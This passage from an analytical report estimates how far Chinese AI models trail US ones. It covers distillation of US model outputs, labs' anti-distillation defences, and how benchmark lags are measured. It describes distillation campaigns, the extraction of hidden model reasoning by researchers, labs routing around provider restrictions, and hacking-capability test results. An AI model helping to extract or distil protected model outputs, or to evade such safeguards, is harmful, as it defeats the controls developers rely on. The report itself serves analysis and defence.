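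The best independent evidence comes from a Reuters review, published by The Straits Times in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In them, Chinese researchers and companies describe using US models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, then training smaller Chinese models on the results, a technique called distillation. Some companies developed software to automate the work. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories.

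These documents are convincing because the people who did the work wrote many of them. They establish that training on US models' answers is widespread in China. They are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's largest models, or about secret campaigns.

In July 2026, independent security researchers recovered some of the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same tests no longer worked after the researchers informed the companies. The results do not show who else had succeeded. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle the accusations about Astra. Similar answers are not enough to prove copying, because models can pick up one another's phrases from ordinary web pages.

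OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in making these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the accusations to defend export controls, arguing that observers wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. Outsiders should therefore check the figures, though these interests don't justify dismissing them.

### How US labs are closing access

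US labs now try to prevent distillation by checking who their customers are, looking for suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and sharing warnings with one another. They also protect their models' reasoning more strictly than the final answers. The US agencies advise them to also give suspected distillers slightly altered or less useful answers. A lab can also reserve its best model for customers it trusts.

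Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards cut the data taken from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic says its system wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use. The company also lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of the measures, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Only Anthropic can measure any of this, and it cannot count extraction it fails to detect.

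### Closing access as a test

If a Chinese lab keeps up by training on the outputs of US models, its lag is a poor guide to what it could do alone. Suppose two labs are both six months behind, but without US models one would be eight months behind and the other eighteen. Their test scores would not show this difference while both labs had access to those models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate home-grown capabilities, based on China's own chips, researchers and data, from those derived from the US. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers as well as distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs would be roughly twice as far behind if they could not follow US labs closely. This covers much more than distillation.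 Labs that follow also save compute by using methods that others have already proven, and can buy the same training tasks more cheaply. Cutting off access to US models would remove only part of the advantage.

There is good evidence that some Chinese capability did not come from US models' outputs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved by training on its own attempts at questions with known answers, and other groups soon got similar gains by applying the published method to small open models. Training on US models' answers also can't explain the compressed attention memory or the 8-bit arithmetic in DeepSeek's V3, both of which the company's engineers described in detail.

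Cutting off Chinese labs' access to US models should help show how much of their ability comes from distillation, which is training on the outputs of those models. If the labs depend on it heavily, their new models should fall further behind within one or two rounds of releases. The gap should grow most in skills such as long programming tasks, for which good examples are scarce, and less in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If the labs keep pace in both, distillation mattered less than US companies claim.

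The evidence from October to December 2026 does not yet provide such a test, because Chinese labs have switched between US providers more than they have lost access. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. OpenAI tightened its protections too, and many Chinese developers then turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If these reports are right, the labs value the outputs of US models enough to keep looking for new sources, and they still had a strong US model to learn from for their autumn releases.

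Zhipu's late release of GLM-5.5 is the clearest case so far of a possible effect from better protection against distillation, but accounts differ on whether that protection or a shortage of chips caused the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. Chinese models have lost ground on the Artificial Analysis index, but its operators changed the tests during the same weeks, and US companies released stronger models.

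The US limits on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, make the next few months even harder to interpret. A weak Chinese model in early 2027 could be the result of too few chips, too little data from US models or both. If the labs that relied most on US models fell behind others with similar computing power, the lack of that data would be the more likely cause.

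## How large the capability gap is and how it is measured

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best US ones. Yet in July some observers said the gap had closed, and in late November the leading Chinese model scored more than a quarter below the leading US one on a widely used index. Much of the confusion comes from expressing the gap variously in months, points and percentages.

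### How to compute a lag in months

A lag in months is a comparison of dates:

1. Take the best Chinese model on a given day and look up its score.
2. Find the first US model that scored at least as high.
3. Count the months from that US model's release to the given day.

The gap can be measured in months using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first US model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months when K2.6 was released.

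The result can change suddenly when a new model appears. On 26 January 2026, the best Chinese model on the index was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.5 points. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was more than nine months. The next day Moonshot released K2.5, which scored 148.2. The first US model to score higher than that was GPT-5, in August 2025, so the lag fell to less than six months. Chinese labs did not make almost four months of progress in a day, so an average over a year or more is a better guide than the figure for any one day.

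The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error puts K2.6 between 148.4 and 159.3 points. At the lower end, K2.6 would have been more than eight months behind, and at the upper end it would have been ahead of every US model then on the index. This range probably overstates the uncertainty about the gap, since the same errors are likely to push many models' scores in the same direction, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

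How long China will need to match today's best US model depends on how fast Chinese models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while Kimi K3 had 157.4, the highest Chinese score listed at the time. The best US score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, so the difference between the two models equals about seven months of US progress. If the best Chinese score rises at the same rate, it will reach 166 in about seven months. If it rises by about 12 points a year, as it did between July 2025 and July 2026, it will take closer to nine. In either case, the best US models will have improved again by then.

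### Epoch AI and CAISI on general ability

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. This is the best long-run estimate, because Epoch applied one index to models from both countries over several years. But the newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the average does not include the strong Chinese releases of 2026.

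The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which every model has an ability and every task has a difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

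A computer estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the observed successes and failures, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. CAISI applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the ability estimates to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

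V4-Pro scored 800 on this scale, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. So on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

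The size of the gap varied widely between tests.

| Test | Task | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
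| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the first four tests V4-Pro was close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it, but on the last three it was 14 to 17 percentage points behind. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

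### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis index had shown a roughly constant gap. CAISI is not a neutral observer, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST. Outsiders also cannot check results from non-public tests, and the abstract puzzles were the only test CAISI listed for an area that made up a fifth of the total.

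On the other hand, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain why V4-Pro did badly on other tests. The lag is also eight and a half months on Epoch's index, where the first US model to beat V4-Pro's original score of 149.1 was GPT-5, with 150.

A better objection is that V4-Pro was not clearly the best Chinese model. CAISI called it the most capable one it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's index and was only five months behind. CAISI's figure is therefore probably too high for China as a whole, though it is a good estimate for DeepSeek.

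CAISI's next estimate was lower. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, puts Zhipu's model at the overall level of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. This result makes it less likely that CAISI was determined to show a growing gap. But part of the drop from eight months to six may be due to a change in the tests. CAISI removed the abstract puzzles, on which V4-Pro had done badly, and added a cybersecurity test. On PortBench, the non-public programming test, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4-Pro.

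### The gap on cybersecurity tasks

Governments closely track how well open-weight models can hack because users can remove the models' safeguards. Their measurements also help measure the overall capability gap, since several groups have tested the same models independently.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute used two kinds of test:

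- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, GLM-5.2 matched US models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
- In a simulated company network, a model had to carry out an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out.

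UK AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them but only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. CAISI's measure also showed GLM-5.2 equalling the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older.

These figures leave out the largest recent advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models by some of the widest margins UK AISI had seen. Matching a US model from February does not show how long Chinese labs will need to match those from April.

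A first indication came in July with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, models had to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best US models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. The two agencies did not convert these results into a gap in months, and their overall score for K3 is based only on the second test.

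In October, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, Epoch had built a cybersecurity index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. If the October index has a similar mix, it gives more weight to this skill, at which K3 did worst, than UK AISI's broader set of tasks does, which could explain why Epoch found a slightly longer lag.

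A fourth group, Lyptus Research, estimated how long a human would need for the hardest tasks each model can do. By this measure, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. All four groups used different tasks and found lags of between four and seven months, so a much shorter or longer lag is unlikely for the models they tested.

### Why a percentage is not a lag

The smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, compared scores in the LiveBench ranking and found that Chinese models trailed by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the year before, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap had fallen to around 3% by October, its lowest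 level so far. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the US lead at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on competition maths, 6% lower on graduate-level science and 55% lower on hacking challenges, although the two models were equally far apart in time in all three cases. When the best models approach 100%, they have little room left to pull ahead, so the percentage gap shrinks even if the gap in time does not.

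The size of a percentage gap also depends on where the index's scale starts. Kimi K3's 157.4 points on Epoch's index are 5% below Astra's 166. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the models would be the same number of points apart, but K3 would be 13% behind. A shrinking percentage gap can still show that Chinese models are improving relative to US ones, provided the tests stay the same and the leading models are not close to the maximum score. Converting the gap into months would require the date when a US model first reached the Chinese model's score.

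In Artificial Analysis figures from late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. This put K3.1 Pro 28% behind, about nine times the LiveBench gap reported a month and a half earlier. The gap was larger partly because US models had improved and partly because Chinese models did somewhat worse on the revised tests, one of which penalises invented facts. These scores are not comparable with those from before the revision.

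### Why the estimates in months disagree

The table lists the estimates that are stated in months.

| Source | Date | Models that trail | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6; about 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
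| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. In July, for example, Kimi K3 took first place in a website programming ranking based on people's votes, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. A lag computed from that result would be zero. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some US models solved close to 90%. The FrontierMath result also shows that V4-Pro's near-perfect scores in school mathematics are little evidence of its ability in difficult mathematics.

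Estimates also disagree because many compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with US ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points. Both are well below its seven-month average for China, but they cover different periods and models. The open-weight group included non-Chinese models such as Meta's Llama and excluded closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. Now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, the two comparisons usually involve the same models. They will differ again if Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba may do with Qwen4-Max.

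Edwards and Emberson also found that the four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, which would take almost seven months to gain at the average rate of 14 to 15 points a year. The gap in points grew faster than the lag in time because US labs released several much stronger models in early 2026. The four-month estimate is also shorter than the five to six months that the simple calculation gives for K2.5 and K2.6 on their release days, evidently because Epoch uses a more lenient rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

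Unreleased models could make the true gap longer than the measured one. US labs finish training models weeks or months before they publish them, and they offer some, like Mythos Preview at first, only to selected customers. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch thinks the real lag could therefore be more than four months. Chinese labs must have unreleased models too, so the effect on the gap depends on the difference between the two countries' delays. If a US lab held back its best model for three months and a Chinese lab held back its own for one, the lag between the labs would be two months longer than the lag between their products, but nobody outside the companies knows how long the actual delays are.

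Journalists also cause confusion when they repeat an estimate without saying what it covers. Tom's Hardware, for example, describes Epoch's estimate of six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, although Epoch had measured only cybersecurity. The same article cites an estimate by Firefox maker Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September 2026.

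### Whether Chinese scores overstate ability

The researcher Gavin Leech has argued that Chinese models are worse than their scores on public tests suggest. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a well-known test, or pick the version of the model that scores best on it. Either practice raises the score more than the ability the test is supposed to measure.

CAISI's results for V4-Pro fit this argument. The model scored almost as high as Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests and much lower on the two that are not public. But those two tests also involve different skills and leave more room for improvement, so tuning may not explain the difference. A fair check would compare old, public questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If Chinese models lost more points than US models on the new questions, tuning would be the likely cause.

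Chinese developers' own claims have consistently implied a smaller gap than outside tests have found. The tests DeepSeek chose implied that V4-Pro lagged by about two months, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight programming model, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. These two cases suggest adding roughly four to six months to the lag implied by a Chinese developer's own tests.

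Small choices in testing also raise scores without any dishonesty. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot tested K3 at its highest effort setting, where it typically writes far more tokens than US models do in similar tests. He also expects K3 to be less useful in practice than its scores suggest.

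US companies have the same reasons to choose flattering tests, so their announcements should be read with the same caution. It is plausible that Chinese scores are more inflated than US ones, but few direct comparisons support this. The concern applies least to estimates such as UK AISI's, because the institute runs its own tasks, and it still found a lag of only four to seven months.

### How earlier judgements have fared

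In April 2023, Ding and Xiao wrote that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. They relied partly on ERNIE 3.0's SuperGLUE result, which mainly showed skill at fine-tuning. Their judgement was too favourable at the time, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and Baidu's first chatbot was a few weeks old, but it describes the following years better.

Two months later the same two researchers and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET published a much more sceptical article in *Foreign Affairs*, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Chinese researchers had told them that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. That estimate was defensible at the time, given how long GLM-130B had taken to match GPT-3, but it was wrong as a forecast, because Epoch has found no gap longer than 14 months since 2023. The article's other main point, that Chinese developers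 depended heavily on foreign research and chips, has held up better.

The boldest claims about how small the gap is date from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, most people in US AI companies and government had assumed a gap of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

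These claims had some basis. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 beat every US model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out only in June, so the lag on this index was little more than a month. On Epoch's index the lag was more than four months, because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached about K3's level in early March. thezvi also put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

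The Korea Times reports that K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. The claim that China had caught up therefore held for less than two months. It was based on the lag on the day of a strong Chinese release, when the lag is always shortest, rather than on the usual lag.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives another reason such claims keep returning. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, but people also look at China's strengths elsewhere, such as its electricity supply or the wide use of its open-weight models, and conclude that China is about to win. The Stanford report encourages this conclusion by presenting its finding that the gap has closed alongside China's 74% share of all AI patents granted in 2024. Patents may matter for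 industry, but they don't measure how good the best models are.

### Whether the lag of 2021 can be estimated

No comparable figure exists for 2021. Epoch's series begins in 2023, and an index of this kind requires results from both countries' models on the same tests. Chinese developers mostly used Chinese tests for their 2021 models and made few comparisons with GPT-3.

The delay between GPT-3 and the first Chinese model of equal ability was probably between 16 and 26 months. It was a little over 16 months if Yuan 1.0 was as good as GPT-3, and 19 months if Titan was the first to match it, but neither team showed that its model did. GLM-130B, the first Chinese model with good evidence of matching GPT-3, came 26 months after it.

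Even this range is hard to compare with the recent estimates. It covers only one US model and mostly one skill, completing text from a few examples, whereas Epoch's average covers many models and includes the effects of post-training. Better evidence is unlikely, because Huawei's team and Baidu never released the weights of their largest 2021 models for others to test.
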